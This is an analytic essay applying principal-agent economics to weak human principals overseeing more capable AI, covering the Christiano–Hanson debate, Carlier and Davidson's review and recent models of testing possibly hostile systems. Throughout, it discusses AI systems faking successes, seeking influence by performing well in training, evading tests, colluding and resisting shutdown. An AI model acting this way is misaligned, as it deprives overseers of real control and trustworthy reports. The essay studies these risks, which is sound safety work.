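# When a Weak Human Principal Directs a Far More Capable AI

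## Principals, agents, and what changes when the principal is weaker

A principal has the right to give orders, and an agent works on the principal's behalf. Clients and shareholders are principals, and the lawyers and managers who work for them are their agents. More and more people are now principals of AI systems, which can take a goal, plan the steps and carry them out with little supervision. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) quotes the standard American legal definition, under which the agent acts "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". Control is the hard part when the principal is weak, meaning that they understand, foresee and can do much less than the agent.

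Some problems arise even when the principal and agent are equally capable. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, trace these problems to the parties having different goals and the agent having information that the principal lacks. Both conditions are necessary. If the agent had different goals but no private information, the principal could write a contract that controlled it perfectly.

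The principal can lack two kinds of information. Hidden action is something the agent does that the principal cannot observe. John Danaher, writing for the technology-ethics institute IEET, gives the example of a buyer who sends someone to find a house and cannot tell how many houses that person looked at. Hidden information is something the agent knows and the principal does not, such as how little the agent would have accepted for the job. Laffont and Martimort add a case in which both parties know what happened but neither can prove it to a court.

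Some of this weakness comes with any delegation. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed in 1968 that a principal picks an agent for its specialised knowledge, and so can never completely check its performance. A patient is weaker than her surgeon in this sense. The weak principal differs in how far this weakness extends.

### What hidden action costs

Economists measure part of the damage as agency rent, the amount an agent earns, beyond the minimum needed to get the work done, because the principal cannot fully observe the work. A model from Ray (2012), in *Microeconomics 2*, shows where this rent comes from.

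A project pays the principal 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The chance of success is 0.8 if the agent makes an effort and 0.4 if it does not. Effort costs the agent 10. The principal sees only whether the project succeeded, so it offers a bonus for success. It cannot fine the agent for failure. Both parties care only about their average return, and the agent has no better option elsewhere.

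If the bonus is *b*, an agent that works expects 0.8*b* − 10, and an idle one expects 0.4*b*. Working is at least as attractive as idling only if 0.4*b* ≥ 10, so the bonus must be at least 25. At that level the agent's expected pay is 0.8 × 25 = 20. Effort costs the agent 10, and the other 10 is rent. The principal expects 80 from the project, pays out 20 and keeps 60. With perfect monitoring, the principal could pay 10 for the effort and keep 70.

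In Ray's general form, with effort cost *E* and success chances *p*₁ with effort and *p*₀ without, the bonus is *E*/(*p*₁ − *p*₀) and the rent is *p*₀*E*/(*p*₁ − *p*₀). The rent equals what an idle agent would collect on average by luck, here 0.4 × 25. It grows as the outcome becomes a poorer guide to effort. If an idle agent succeeded 70 per cent of the time instead of 40, the bonus would have to be 100, the whole value of the project. The principal would then do better to offer no bonus and accept idleness.

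Two changes to the example show what the rent depends on. First, suppose the principal can impose fines. It could then pay 15 for success and charge 10 for failure. The gap between the two outcomes is still 25, so the agent still works, but its average pay falls to 10 and the rent disappears. Hidden action is expensive in the original example because the principal cannot fine the agent for failure.

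Suppose again that the principal cannot fine the agent, but now also receives an inspector's report. Whether or not the project succeeds, the report is favourable 90 per cent of the time if the agent worked and 30 per cent of the time if it did not. The principal pays only when the project succeeds and the report is favourable. By Ray's formula for such signals, the bonus falls to about 16.7, expected pay to 12 and the rent to 2.

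| Arrangement | Agent's expected pay | Rent | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect monitoring | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Outcome and inspector's report | 12 | 2 | 68 |
| Outcome only | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| No bonus, no effort | 0 | 0 | 40 |

An imperfect inspector recovers most of the principal's loss, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise an agent without seeing everything it does. But the principal has to know how reliable the inspector is. If idle agents get favourable reports as often as working ones, the rent returns to 10.

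### What the example takes for granted

The principal in this example knows everything that matters except whether the agent worked. It knows every action open to the agent, how much effort each takes and how likely each is to succeed. It can also enforce the contract, an assumption Laffont and Martimort make explicit by supposing a benevolent court that punishes either party for breaking the agreement. Tom Davidson and a co-author report in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that most models in the field assume both a well-informed principal and an enforceable contract. Researchers disagree about how much we can learn from the economics without these assumptions.

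A weak principal may lack both advantages. To see why the first matters, suppose the agent has a third option that the principal has never thought of. For a cost of 2, it can produce something worthless that looks like a success. Under the bonus of 25, honest work leaves the agent with 10 and faking leaves it with 23, so it fakes. The principal pays 25 for nothing and ends up 85 worse off than it expected, while the agent is only 13 better off. The bonus was right for the problem the principal knew about, but it also makes faking worthwhile, and raising it would only make faking more profitable. Agency rent is also a poor measure of the harm, because most of what the principal lost did not go to anyone.

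If the principal loses the second advantage, so that the agent can take the 25 however the project turns out, no bonus gives the agent a reason to work.

### Bostrom's two agency problems

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two agency problems in building a very capable AI. One is between the sponsor and the developers. A government or an investor pays engineers to build the system and needs them to serve its interests rather than their own. This may be difficult, but both parties are human and the usual remedies are available. Danaher mentions various kinds of oversight and paying managers in company stock.

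The other problem is between the developers and the AI. The developers have to ensure that the system pursues the goals they want, even once it is more capable than they are. Bostrom thinks watching its behavior is not enough, because a system might behave well only while it is weak and under observation. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* describes the two kinds of methods he turns to instead. Capability control limits what the AI can do, for example by cutting it off from the outside world. Motivation selection shapes what it tries to do. Developers would have to put either in place before the system surpassed them.

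Solving the sponsor's problem does not solve the developers' problem, because perfectly loyal engineers can still build a system that does something nobody asked for. Conversely, an AI may follow its developers faithfully while they neglect the sponsor or the customer. Kolt observes that for-profit companies build the most advanced AI agents, and that these agents do not by default show users the single-minded loyalty the law expects of a human agent.

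The same guide quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who doubts that the developers' problem is so hard. He expects people to scrutinise AI systems closely and change their algorithms whenever the results are unwelcome, and he thinks it highly improbable that engineers would build a system nobody could alter. He may well be right about most mistakes by most systems. But his view assumes that people will notice a bad decision and still be able to correct it, and a weak principal may lack those abilities.

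### The gap in 2026

The extent to which people who direct AI systems are already weak principals depends on the task. Kolt describes agents that split a goal into steps, store what they need to remember, and operate websites, company databases and payment systems. Their clearest advantages are speed and number. A developer can copy a trained system as often as it likes, and no human supervisor can follow the work of thousands of copies. In some technical fields, agents also have skills that most of their users lack. Kolt cites several studies in which AI agents broke into websites on their own, something few users could do or check.

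In other respects, people still have the advantage. Kolt thinks the problem with AI agents is often a lack of competence rather than goodwill, especially when a task falls outside their training data. His example is a customer-service agent that meets an unfamiliar case and gets its own company's policy wrong. An ordinary employee would catch that mistake. The user also usually knows more than the agent about the work's purpose.

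Many of the systems Kolt discusses date from 2023 to early 2025, and models have improved since, so he probably understates the gap between principal and agent. But a person who can't judge an agent's code may still be able to judge its travel bookings, and the idea that principals will be weak at judging every kind of task is still an assumption about later systems.

### Formal authority, real authority and nominal control

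A principal can keep its position but lose control. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's directors, but often little control over them. Top executives may dominate the directors, yet approve whatever the divisions propose. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this can happen without anyone usurping the right to decide, because a poorly informed principal does best to approve what a better-informed agent suggests.

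Nominal control is formal authority without real authority. The principal still signs the orders and could legally refuse, but its signature no longer affects what happens. An agent that wants what the principal wants may still serve it very well, but the principal has no protection if the agent turns out to want something else. The principal may not notice that it has lost real authority, since it still receives requests for approval.

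### Three questions

Three questions help to tell real control from nominal control.

A principal's instructions can leave out much of what it wants. Kolt discusses a test for AI agents proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind: turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platform the agent may use, what it may sell or how it may win customers. Human agents face the same gaps, and the law requires them to reasonably infer what the principal wants. A weak principal has the added problem that some methods are beyond its imagination, so it cannot forbid them. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that when people leave something they care about out of an AI system's objective, the system will often push that thing to an extreme.

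In the worked example, the principal could at least recognise a success. A weak principal may not be able to, because judging the work takes the skill it hired the agent for. Kolt cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who see something close to a contradiction in asking humans to check systems meant to outperform them. One response is to have other AI systems do the checking. This is one approach in scalable oversight, which looks for ways to let a weaker supervisor judge a stronger system's work. The principal then has to trust the checker, which may share the agent's faults.

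A weak principal may be unable to enforce its decisions. An employer can dismiss or sue a human agent, but Kolt doubts that these remedies carry over to AI agents. Shutting down an AI agent may cost too much if a business has come to depend on it, and a capable enough agent might resist. Fines and prison would not deter a system that does not value money or freedom. Developers could train it to value them, but an agent with its own money to protect has a conflict of interest with its principal, and one that values its freedom has a reason to avoid being switched off.

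A clear failure on any one of the questions can leave the principal in control in name only. A working off switch is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. The principal in the worked example could say what it wanted and enforce the contract, but it lost 10 out of 70 because it lacked information about what the agent had done.

### The king and the brain

Two kinds of comparison help in picturing a weak principal. In the first, the human principal is a king who is a child or has dementia, and the AI is the able minister who governs in his name. The court consists of the people and institutions that inform the king, interpret his orders and check that others carry them out. Its counterparts for an AI system are the staff, auditors and regulators on whom the principal relies, who may be no more competent than the king. The second comparison comes from neuroscience. Steven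 Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a steering subsystem, the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies innate drives and reward signals, and a learning subsystem, including the cortex, which learns its content within a lifetime. Here the steering subsystem is the weak principal and the learning subsystem is the capable agent. A king gives orders in words and depends on others to obey them, whereas the brainstem works without words and helps determine what the cortex comes to want.

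## A child monarch with brilliant ministers: what economics does and does not show

A child who inherits a throne needs ministers, and it seems obvious that the child should want able ones. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, used this example in 2019 to argue that people need not fear AI agents merely because the agents are smarter. He was answering Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected people to lose control of such agents gradually. Others joined in, and the debate turned to whether economic models of delegation apply to a weak principal at all.

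### Christiano's scenario

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes two ways people could lose control without any single machine suddenly seizing power. The first arises because some goals are easier to measure than others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whichever works. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning can search a vast number of strategies for reaching a measurable goal, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goals.

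People will therefore give AI systems proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they really want. A police system might aim to reduce reported crime, and an investment system to raise its owner's wealth on paper. This works early on. Later, suppressing complaints may lower reported crime more easily than preventing crime does. Investors may end up "surrounded by advisors who manipulate them into thinking they've had an impact".

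At first people notice such failures and choose better proxies. Christiano thinks the repairs will eventually become too complicated for human reasoning, so people will automate them too, and the automated repairs will again optimize for something measurable. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really will be getting richer for a while.

In the other scenario, humans lose control to systems that seek influence for themselves. Such a system has good reason to perform well in training, because that is how it gains influence. Its trainers may therefore be unable to distinguish it from a system that shares their goals. Christiano does not know how often training would produce influence-seekers, but he worries because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence. On the other hand, training changes systems gradually, and it might instil roughly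 the right goals before any system was sophisticated enough to perform well just to gain influence. If influence-seekers did spread through armies and bureaucracies, Christiano writes, leaders might discover one day "that despite their nominal authority they don't actually have control", for example when an automated army ignores a general's order.

### Hanson's reply

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson takes Christiano to mean that more capable AI agents will collect so much more rent, and do so much less of what people want, that people will end up worse off. He finds nothing in the economics of delegation to support this. If people do twice as much through agents, he thinks they will probably lose about twice as much to imperfect delegation, and the agents will gain about twice as much rent. People would still be better off, because the benefits would double too.

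Economists have found many things that make agency problems worse. Hanson lists hidden information and actions, noisy outcomes, impatience, risk aversion, and agents who are hard to replace or can coordinate with each other, but he does not list the agent's intelligence. Most models assume that the agent is perfectly rational, and they typically find that rents are modest.

The worked example of the project worth 100 shows why his view is plausible. In that example, effort raised the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8, and the principal kept 60 after leaving the agent a rent of 10. Suppose the principal hires an abler agent, whose effort raises the chance to 0.95. Success is now better evidence of work, so the bonus can fall from 25 to about 18.2. The rent falls to 7.3 and the principal keeps 77.7. If the abler agent also does better when idle, succeeding 55 per cent of the time, the bonus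 returns to 25 and the rent rises to 13.75. The principal then keeps 71.25, which is still more than the 60 it kept with the weaker agent.

Hanson then imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage the kingdom. He finds it far from obvious that the child does worse with a smarter minister, and even less obvious that the child does worst with the smartest possible ministers. He suspects the opposite. He concludes that anyone who thinks AI is radically different from other cases of delegation needs to argue for that view.

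He adds that even a severe problem might not be worth working on long before anyone knows the details. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later version of this point, where Hanson says that people in 1500 could have done little to work out how to control the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century. This part of his case is much weaker now, because companies use AI agents and researchers can study how they fail.

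Christiano replied in the comments that the standard models assume the principal is perfectly rational too. He argued that a principal who cannot work out a fact is in the same position as one who cannot observe it, so a smarter agent causes the same problems as a better-informed one. Hanson answered that only some kinds of information cause problems, chiefly information about the agent's own ability and effort, and that smarter agents do not obviously have much more of that information. The worked example is consistent with both views. An abler agent helps the principal when its ability makes success a clearer sign of effort, but it may harm the principal when its ability lets it pass off idleness as effort.

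Christiano also thought Hanson had overlooked competition between kingdoms. If a neighbouring king acquires much smarter advisers, the child has to rely more and more on its own advisers to keep up, until the kingdom's affairs are too complex for the child to follow. Each step is sensible, since refusing would mean falling behind. Hanson wanted a model in which both competitors lose when the pool of available agents improves, and Christiano did not offer one in reply.

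### Rulers whose regents removed them

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, compared Hanson's example with historical cases. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector, the future Richard III, deposed him and then probably had him killed. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the main administrator removed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong's third case, the Guangxu Emperor of China, fits less well. He came to the throne as a small child but was in his twenties when the Empress Dowager Cixi put him under house arrest.

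A commenter objected that Armstrong had picked out the failures. A list of deposed children leaves out Louis XIV of France, who became king at four and reigned for 72 years, and the many adults whose advisers overthrew them. The commenter wanted to compare the rates for children and adults, but nobody in the exchange produced them. If ministers deposed children no more often than adults, that would be some evidence that the gap in ability between ruler and minister does not make betrayal more likely. The commenter admitted this evidence would be limited, because the ministers in both groups were about equally wise, and wiser ones might behave differently. Armstrong replied that he had used children only because Hanson had, and that he mainly wanted to point out a kind of failure that economists rarely list.

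Armstrong also had an argument that does not depend on children. Economists mostly study agents whom courts, employers or rivals can punish, and he thought agents betray their principals as fully as possible when they can get away with it. Hanson's conclusion would then hold only if institutions could detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents, and Armstrong did not think people could count on that. A reply on Hanson's blog pointed out that lawyers, sociologists and political scientists use the same models, and that a few betrayals do not show that smarter agents are worse. Both points are true, but Hanson granted that the models usually leave out norms and laws.

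Edward V's fate supports Armstrong's point about punishment better than it supports any claim about intelligence. Richard needed little cunning, because he had custody of the boy and could act in his name, and no one could stop him. An adult king with no loyal soldiers might have fared no better.

### A request for models

Hanson also wrote, in the comments on his post, that economists have models in which a boundedly rational principal, one that cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows, hires a perfectly rational agent. He said these models "don't display huge added agency rents", a claim that others could check. Such models would be the best theoretical evidence available about weak principals.

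The subject came up again in November 2019, in the comments on Asya Bergal's interview with Hanson, *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* (2019). *All of RobinHanson's Comments + Replies* preserves part of the exchange. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum LessWrong, asked which models Hanson meant. Hanson linked to a Google Scholar search for "principal agent". Dai replied that this did not answer the question, and that neither Google Scholar nor the five review papers cited in Hanson's post had turned up a model of this kind. Hanson then suggested adding "bounded rationality" to the search and linked to three papers. Another commenter reported that in all three, either the agent alone was bounded or both parties were equally bounded. When someone else pressed the same point, Hanson said he was not sure what a "very limited" principal would be.

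Hanson therefore never backed up his claim about these models. He may still be right that a bounded principal would pay only modest rents, but nobody in the exchange could point to a model that showed it.

### What Carlier and Davidson found

*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), by Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, draws on a more thorough search. They consulted several contract theorists and found only two papers in which the principal is more boundedly rational than the agent. A LessWrong moderator recommended the review but noted that it didn't explain how they had searched, so nobody could repeat the search or see what it might have missed.

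The shortage exists because economists who study limited rationality usually have in mind a firm that profits from its customers' mistakes. The firm writes the contract, so it is the principal, and the customer is the boundedly rational agent. Takuro Yamashita, an economist whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, said that researchers could put the limits on the principal instead but have mostly had no reason to.

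Principal-agent models usually assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Carlier and Davidson think this assumption matters most for an older scenario, associated with Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which one system rapidly becomes far more capable than any human and pursues a simple goal in a way its designers never foresaw. A model with this assumption excludes such an accident, because its principal foresees everything the agent could do.

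They put a similar case to another economist, Daniel Garrett. A principal rewards an AI system for reducing carbon dioxide, believing that capturing and storing it is the only way. The system knows of a chemical reaction that would also reduce carbon dioxide but would indirectly kill everyone. Garrett said that anyone can write down such a model, and that the principal could end up paying the agent to kill everyone. He suspected that economists give the case little attention because the conclusion is so immediate. But he warned against taking their silence to mean that "these kinds of incentives with perverse outcomes cannot happen".

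Carlier and Davidson describe one of the few models of an unaware principal. In this model, a worker improves short-term results at the expense of the employer's future profits, and the employer does not realise that the worker can do this. They found nothing surprising in the model, because its assumptions determined the result.

Hanson disagreed that this makes such models useless. Economists find supply and demand very useful, though it is a simple model whose conclusions follow directly from its assumptions. He also argued that ordinary employers are unaware of many things, and that economists would have had strong reason to model this if it often ruined them. Davidson agreed that the accident scenario requires unawareness on a much larger scale than any seen before, and counted this against the scenario. But he thought a sudden and massive gap in intelligence could quite naturally produce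 such unawareness.

Economists have some experience with incomplete contracts, which leave things out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, proposes the study of these contracts as a framework for thinking about AI. The framework helps a principal who knows the contract has gaps and can keep a right to step in when something unexpected happens, but it helps much less if the principal doesn't notice that anything has happened.

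The results are also brittle, meaning that small changes in the assumptions can change the conclusion. Carlier and Davidson quote the textbook *Contract Theory*, which says that economists have found very few general results about the best contract. Hanson said that people could make this complaint about any theory in any field. He has a point, since brittleness alone is a poor reason to ignore the economics. But he did not answer the more specific problem that economists lack models with weak principals.

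He did correct Carlier and Davidson's review, which had said that he saw strong evidence in the literature against very high rents. He replied that he had only placed the burden of argument on people who think AI is radically different. If he is right about the burden, Garrett's example partly meets it, because it identifies the assumption that would have to fail.

The reviewers were less worried about enforcing contracts. They thought enforcement was plausible while AI systems are about as smart as humans, or if other powerful AI systems do the enforcing, and that people would promptly stop using agents they could not hold to a contract. Another commenter doubted that people would stop, because the benefits of using the agents might outweigh the losses for a long time. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave another reason for doubt, comparing delegation to AI with hiring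 100 billion employees. By the time people want to reverse the decision, they have no other way to get the work done, and the employees are powerful enough to stop them.

### One unforeseen action

Suppose the faked success in the worked example also causes damage that costs the principal another 500. The damage costs the agent nothing, so it still prefers to fake. The principal expected to keep 60 but instead loses 525, the damage plus the bonus of 25, and so ends up 585 worse off than expected.

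Let *p* be the chance that an action like this exists and that the agent finds it. If the contract is fixed at a bonus of 25, the principal's expected payoff is 60(1 − *p*) − 525*p*, or 60 − 585*p*. If the principal would have nothing without the agent, it gains from delegating only when *p* is below 60/585, about 10 per cent.

| Damage from the fake | Principal ends with | Delegation pays if *p* is below |
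|---|---|---|
| 0 | −25 | 71% |
| 50 | −75 | 44% |
| 500 | −525 | 10% |
| 5,000 | −5,025 | 1.2% |

The disaster at minus 525 came from assuming that the agent had a very harmful option that the principal did not know about, not from the theory of hidden action. A standard model leaves that option out, and its principal can never do worse than by refusing to delegate. Neither model can show whether such an option exists, because that depends on what the agent can do in the world and what the principal has thought of.

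The same calculation applies to a child monarch choosing between the original agent and the abler one, whose effort succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Assume that the original agent is too limited to find the fake. The abler agent is worth 17.7 more to the principal if it works honestly, but if it fakes, the principal ends at about minus 518. The principal should therefore prefer the abler agent only if the chance of a harmful fake is below about 3 per cent. Hanson is right that ability is valuable to the child, but a small chance of disaster can outweigh that value.

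A principal may also knowingly accept such a risk. Carlier and Davidson note that under competitive pressure, as in wartime, delegating could be worthwhile for each principal while leaving humanity worse off. If the damage of 500 in the worked example falls entirely on other people, the principal loses only the 25 it pays for the fake, so it gains from delegating as long as *p* is below 71 per cent. When the damage to others is included, delegation does more harm than good if *p* is above 10 per cent. More careful principals would not solve this problem, because the principal already understands the risk and other people suffer the damage.

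### Wealth and influence

Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario does not need the enormous rents that Hanson attributed to it. He expects AI systems to collect ordinary rents and grow rich on them, as a new competitor to humanity. People would probably become richer too. He compares this to the rise of China, which he thinks makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict.

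He expects people to lose relative influence, their share of control over the future. Suppose human wealth grows from 100 to 300 while AI systems pursuing their own goals come to hold 700. People are three times as rich, but their share of total wealth has fallen from 100 to 30 per cent. If people and the AI systems then disagree about how to use land, energy or outer space, people may lose.

The agency models can estimate how much rent an agent gets, but not what it does with the money afterwards. If an employee saves his wages, buys a gun and shoots his employer, no calculation of agency rent includes the employer's loss. Most of the harm Christiano fears is of this kind, so his scenario could happen even if rents are modest. Carlier and Davidson still thought Hanson's reading was reasonable, because the original essay describes proxies diverging from what people want and suggests that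 life gets worse. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher they consulted, had read it the same way. He was sceptical because people have relied on more and more proxies since the industrial revolution and their lives have kept improving.

Hanson minds the loss of influence less. He has compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they need locals who are law-abiding enough to respect their property. A small share of an immensely rich economy could then pay for a very comfortable life. Christiano thinks property rights are less secure than this, especially in space, where hardly any exist yet. They therefore disagree about how long the law would protect owners who can no longer defend themselves, and whether comfort without influence would be good enough.

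They do agree that AI systems would become rich through agency rents. Without rents, the wealth that AI creates could go to the systems' owners, so the size of the rents matters a great deal. Carlier and Davidson see reasons why rents could be high or low. Complex and opaque tasks are hard to monitor, which raises rents. Competition should lower them, because developers can copy an AI system far more easily than they can train another worker.

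Competition may help less than expected, though. In the worked example, if a rival agent offered to work for a bonus of 15, it would expect 6 from idling and only 2 from working. It would therefore idle once hired, and the principal would gain nothing from the lower bonus. Competition helps if the principal can find an agent that is easier to motivate. If effort cost the agent 5 instead of 10, the bonus could fall to 12.5 and the rent to 5.

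An AI system also has to be able to keep what it earns. Carlier and Davidson point out that a system that users switch off after each task can hardly save anything. AI systems generally don't receive wages either, but Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power could take the place of money, since a system might use any surplus for its own purposes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) goes further, arguing in its discussion of delegation that incentive pay, the usual remedy for human managers, "has no purchase" on AI agents. If so, the bonus in the worked example stands for whatever a system's training has led it to pursue, and the principal may not know exactly what that is.

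### Models from 2025 and 2026

Economists and computer scientists have since built agency models with AI in mind. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues for this approach because AI agents may have their own goals and know things their principals do not. But many of the new models still give the principal most of the advantages it had in earlier ones.

In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the agent misunderstands the world, while the principal knows how actions lead to results and has a list of mistaken beliefs the agent might hold. The principal offers contracts, watches how the agent responds, works out which beliefs are likely, and then finds the cheapest contract that will still motivate the agent. This could be useful for managing an unreliable AI system, but the child monarch's situation is the reverse, because there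 the principal understands less than the agent.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) comes closer. In it, the principal has limited ability to observe or interpret what the agent does, and can reward it only for outcomes and for the resources it has left. The agent has limited liability, so some losses fall on the principal alone. One example is an AI assistant that expects a dissatisfied user to stop using it. The assistant loses nothing more after the user leaves, but a very disruptive answer could keep harming the user long afterwards, so the assistant may be willing to take a risk that the user would refuse.

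*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes a firm owner with an AI agent whose goals are partly the firm's expected profit and partly its own score on an unauthorised task. The agent divides its computing capacity between the two. When losses become more likely, work for the firm is worth less to the agent, so it diverts more capacity to the unauthorised task. The firm therefore loses more of the agent's work when its business is in danger. This problem comes from the agent's divided goals, so it could also occur with an owner as clever as the agent.

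*AI Alignment as a Principal-Agent Problem*, a self-published tutorial, includes the agent's capability in its model. As the agent becomes more capable, monitoring takes more resources and achieves less, and incentives are also limited because the agent has better alternatives elsewhere. This contradicts Hanson's view that intelligence makes little difference. But the model is simple, and it is evidence against his view only if monitoring a more capable agent really is harder, which is the point in dispute.

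*Friend or Foe* (2025) comes closest to describing a weak principal. A human designer wants an AI system's help with a decision but does not know the true probabilities involved or whether the system wants to help or do harm. The system knows the probabilities. A helpful system reports them truthfully, while a hostile one may lie as long as the designer would consider its report possible. The aim is to limit the damage by controlling how much information and discretion the system gets, without first finding out whether it is helpful or hostile.

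*Friend or Foe* also summarises work by Chen and colleagues (2024), who try to identify hostile systems by testing them. The principal mixes tests with real tasks, and the system cannot tell which is which or fully remember what came before. With enough tests, the principal does as well as it would if nothing were hidden, because a hostile system either gives itself away or behaves well to avoid detection. A system that misbehaves on 5 per cent of tasks would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of passing 100 independent tests. But a weak principal has difficulty marking the tests, and running more of them does not help if it cannot recognise a bad answer.

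The designer in *Friend or Foe* chooses between two actions and knows what both are. Its only weakness is that a hostile system can trick it into choosing the wrong one. The system cannot do anything the designer has never thought of.

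## A demented king and an incompetent court: how the model works

A king with dementia gets worse over time, unlike a child monarch, who grows up and can learn in the meantime. He may forget in the evening what he ordered in the morning, and he tends to agree with whoever spoke to him last. In this comparison, his courtiers are not much sharper than he is, but the kingdom is large and full of capable people who mostly still take his orders. The comparison is useful because it separates a ruler's judgment from his subjects' obedience, which usually go together.

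### King, court and realm

The king stands for a human principal, who may be a single user, a company's board or a whole electorate. The court stands for the human institutions around that principal, including staff, auditors, regulators and the press. The realm is everyone who does the work, and it stands for the AI. It can do far more than the king and court could manage themselves. The realm need not be hostile, and most subjects simply do their jobs.

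Hanson's rich twelve-year-old can realise that she knows nothing about harbours and leave them to someone else, but the king may be confident and wrong. He also struggles to say what he wants. If he wants peace at breakfast and war after an hour with his general, obedient subjects have no single order to follow. He can find out what his subjects have done only by asking the court, and he depends on other people to enforce his decisions.

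The court is supposed to make up for all this, and an able one could make a demented king fairly harmless. But an incompetent court passes on bad information, garbles the orders and misses the mistakes.

The comparison probably makes control look easier than it would be with a very capable AI. A realm has many people with different interests who find it hard to act together, and few of them are cleverer than the king was in his prime. An AI could be one system running in thousands of copies, each more capable than anyone at court.

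### When the court is the agent

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses Chinese administrative history to develop another version of the comparison, in which the AI is the court itself. Emperors kept the right to decide but could not read every report from a huge territory, so the officials who sorted the reports and drafted the replies did much of the governing. Niu expects the same to happen to people who rely on AI systems to find documents, summarise them and draft decisions.

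Niu's three examples show different ways a court can take over. Tang dynasty emperors used palace eunuchs as messengers because the civil service carried military orders too slowly for them. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to choose which reports the emperor saw first, so they could influence his decisions without forging anything. For example, news of a famine could reach him too late to affect his decision to approve a campaign.

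The Ming dynasty's Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister in 1380 to keep power for himself, and was left with more paperwork than one man could handle. Secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each document. Only the emperor could use the vermilion brush, with which he approved the draft or wrote another. He could approve a draft with a stroke of the brush, but to reject it he had to work through the whole matter again.

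In the oldest example, Zhao Gao, chancellor of the Qin dynasty, presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him, some of whom agreed that it was a horse. Zhao Gao learned from their answers who would contradict him. He later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer, and fear kept most officials from contradicting him again.

Niu compares this with training in which people rate a model's answers, because a model can learn to agree with users who are wrong. The comparison is loose because the officials lied to please the chancellor, whereas a flattering model pleases the king himself. That may be worse if the king is easily swayed.

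The Ming example fits AI systems better. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer filed a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. Niu blames the effort of checking a polished draft more than the lawyer's carelessness. But unlike the model's incompetent court, the institutions around the lawyer worked. Somebody outside the lawyer's office could still look up the cases, so the fabrication came out and the judge punished the lawyer.

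Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded AI failures where states were more capable and more digitised. Capable administrations may deal with failures before the public hears of them, or they may just as well have fewer failures. Counts of public incidents are not enough to tell which.

A better court would help the king if the AI is the realm, but if the AI is the court, he needs a way to learn about the realm without relying on it. An AI agent that does the work and also writes the report on it is both realm and court, so hiring more people to read its reports may not help much.

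### Why the realm obeys

People obey rulers who cannot judge for several reasons, and each might or might not apply to an AI.

One is legitimacy, the belief that the king has a right to give orders, however badly he gives them. It can restrain even someone with the power to ignore it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for up to six months. Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks this worked because the dictator was not vastly more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he had refused.

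An AI might respect human authority if its developers managed to train it to, but that amounts to solving the problem of giving it the right goals, so legitimacy adds no separate protection. Legitimacy may offer more protection when other people respect it. For example, a bank that accepts only a human director's signature limits even an AI that has no respect for directors, as long as people still run the bank and the director reads what she signs.

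Officials also need the king, because their posts, incomes and power over other people depend on his name. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) models a subordinate who repeatedly chooses how loyal to be to a dictator, and this loyalty determines the dictator's chance of survival. A subordinate with poor prospects under anyone else has good reason to keep the dictator in place. An AI system that depends on its owner for computing power, access to accounts and legal permission to act is in a similar position. This dependence is probably the strongest of the bonds while it lasts, but it weakens as soon as the system can get those things elsewhere.

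Rivalry helps too, because a treasurer who steals has to worry that the chancellor will report him and take his job. Holden Karnofsky hopes people could set AI systems against each other in this way. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on his blog Cold Takes, he borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants want to help, some only want to please the child, and some want to take the money. If the applicants criticise each other, the child may only need to check a few basic facts to find the best one.

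This could work even for a fairly weak principal, because checking an accusation is often easier than discovering the wrongdoing. But the child still has to be able to check the facts, and the applicants must not collude. Copies of a single model may have nothing to compete over. They may also miss the same things, and then even honest rivalry would not help.

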